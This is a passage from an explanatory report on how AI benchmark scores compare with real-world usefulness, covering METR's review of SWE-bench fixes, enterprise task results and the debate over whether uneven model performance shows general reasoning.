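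These results come from two benchmarks, and companies might see different results in their own products. Evidence from practice is more limited but consistent with them. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) summarizes a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of 306 people who build agents for real use. Respondents named reliability as their main difficulty, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

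### Work that people would accept

Passing a benchmark's automatic check can also be easier than satisfying the person who needs the work. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real faults in public software, and a program tests each fix. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four people who maintain such software review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who had written them. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

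The reviewers also looked at 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, approval rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, and the reviewers would have turned down about half of the fixes that passed the automatic test. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

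Approval also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but that estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence that approval lags. Unlike a human programmer, the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the rejected submissions.

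Scores are also uneven on tasks taken from business. *AlphaEval* (2026) collected 94 tasks from companies' actual requirements. Average scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 with one agent program and 53.5 with another, so part of a model's apparent ability depends on the software around it.

The effect on finished products is harder to measure. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a 2026 study by Demirer, Yang and Musolff of 100,000 software developers, in which AI agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Unreliable code could explain some of the difference, but so could the time people need to plan, review and market a product.

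### What uneven ability says about general reasoning

Stanford HAI uses the term "jagged intelligence" for a model's mix of very strong and very weak results. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

Some researchers count failures on simple items against any claim of general reasoning. A person who understands a rule can apply it wherever it fits, so a model that breaks a rule only in certain positions, as o4-mini and GPT-5.2 did in Checker Jumping, has probably learned something narrower than the rule. On this view, success on hard problems doesn't establish general reasoning, because a large collection of narrow methods could also solve many of them. Romanou and colleagues add that their results contradict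 a common assumption that sensitivity to wording disappears in larger models.

Others reply that people are uneven too. A good mathematician may be poor at mental arithmetic, and few people could write out a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Many of the models' failures have also been short-lived. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 70.3% on the standard setup by November, and models solved even the million-move Tower of Hanoi once they had help. Other failures came from faults in the test, such as the river crossings that had no solution. Clock reading also depends on vision, so a poor score may be weak evidence about reasoning.

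The strongest argument that models can reason comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written, and a long proof fails if one essential step is wrong. These results are very hard to explain without reasoning, even if the same models fail at reading clocks.

Proofs establish that a model can reason about hard problems, even though its failures on easy ones show that it doesn't reason reliably everywhere. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call this reasoning "general", and three kinds of evidence bear on it.

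The perturbation studies described earlier mostly report scores for models alone, so they usually don't show how people do on the same altered questions. If irrelevant clauses and unfamiliar rules lower people's accuracy as much as they lower models' accuracy, the drops are weak evidence that models lack general reasoning. The argument from simple failures becomes much stronger if the changes barely affect people.

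Another question is whether new models stop making a kind of mistake or only get the published examples right. Developers can train on any failure that becomes well known, so a fair test needs fresh items for each generation of models. Like any comparison of brittleness, it should also allow for differences in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly reliable, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks.

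The third is how a model performs with and without help, such as tools and repeated attempts. One success in many attempts is enough for a proof, because a checker can confirm which attempt is correct, but it is not enough for customer service. Someone who judges a model by its best work with help will credit it with more general ability than someone who judges it by single attempts on routine tasks, even when both see the same results.
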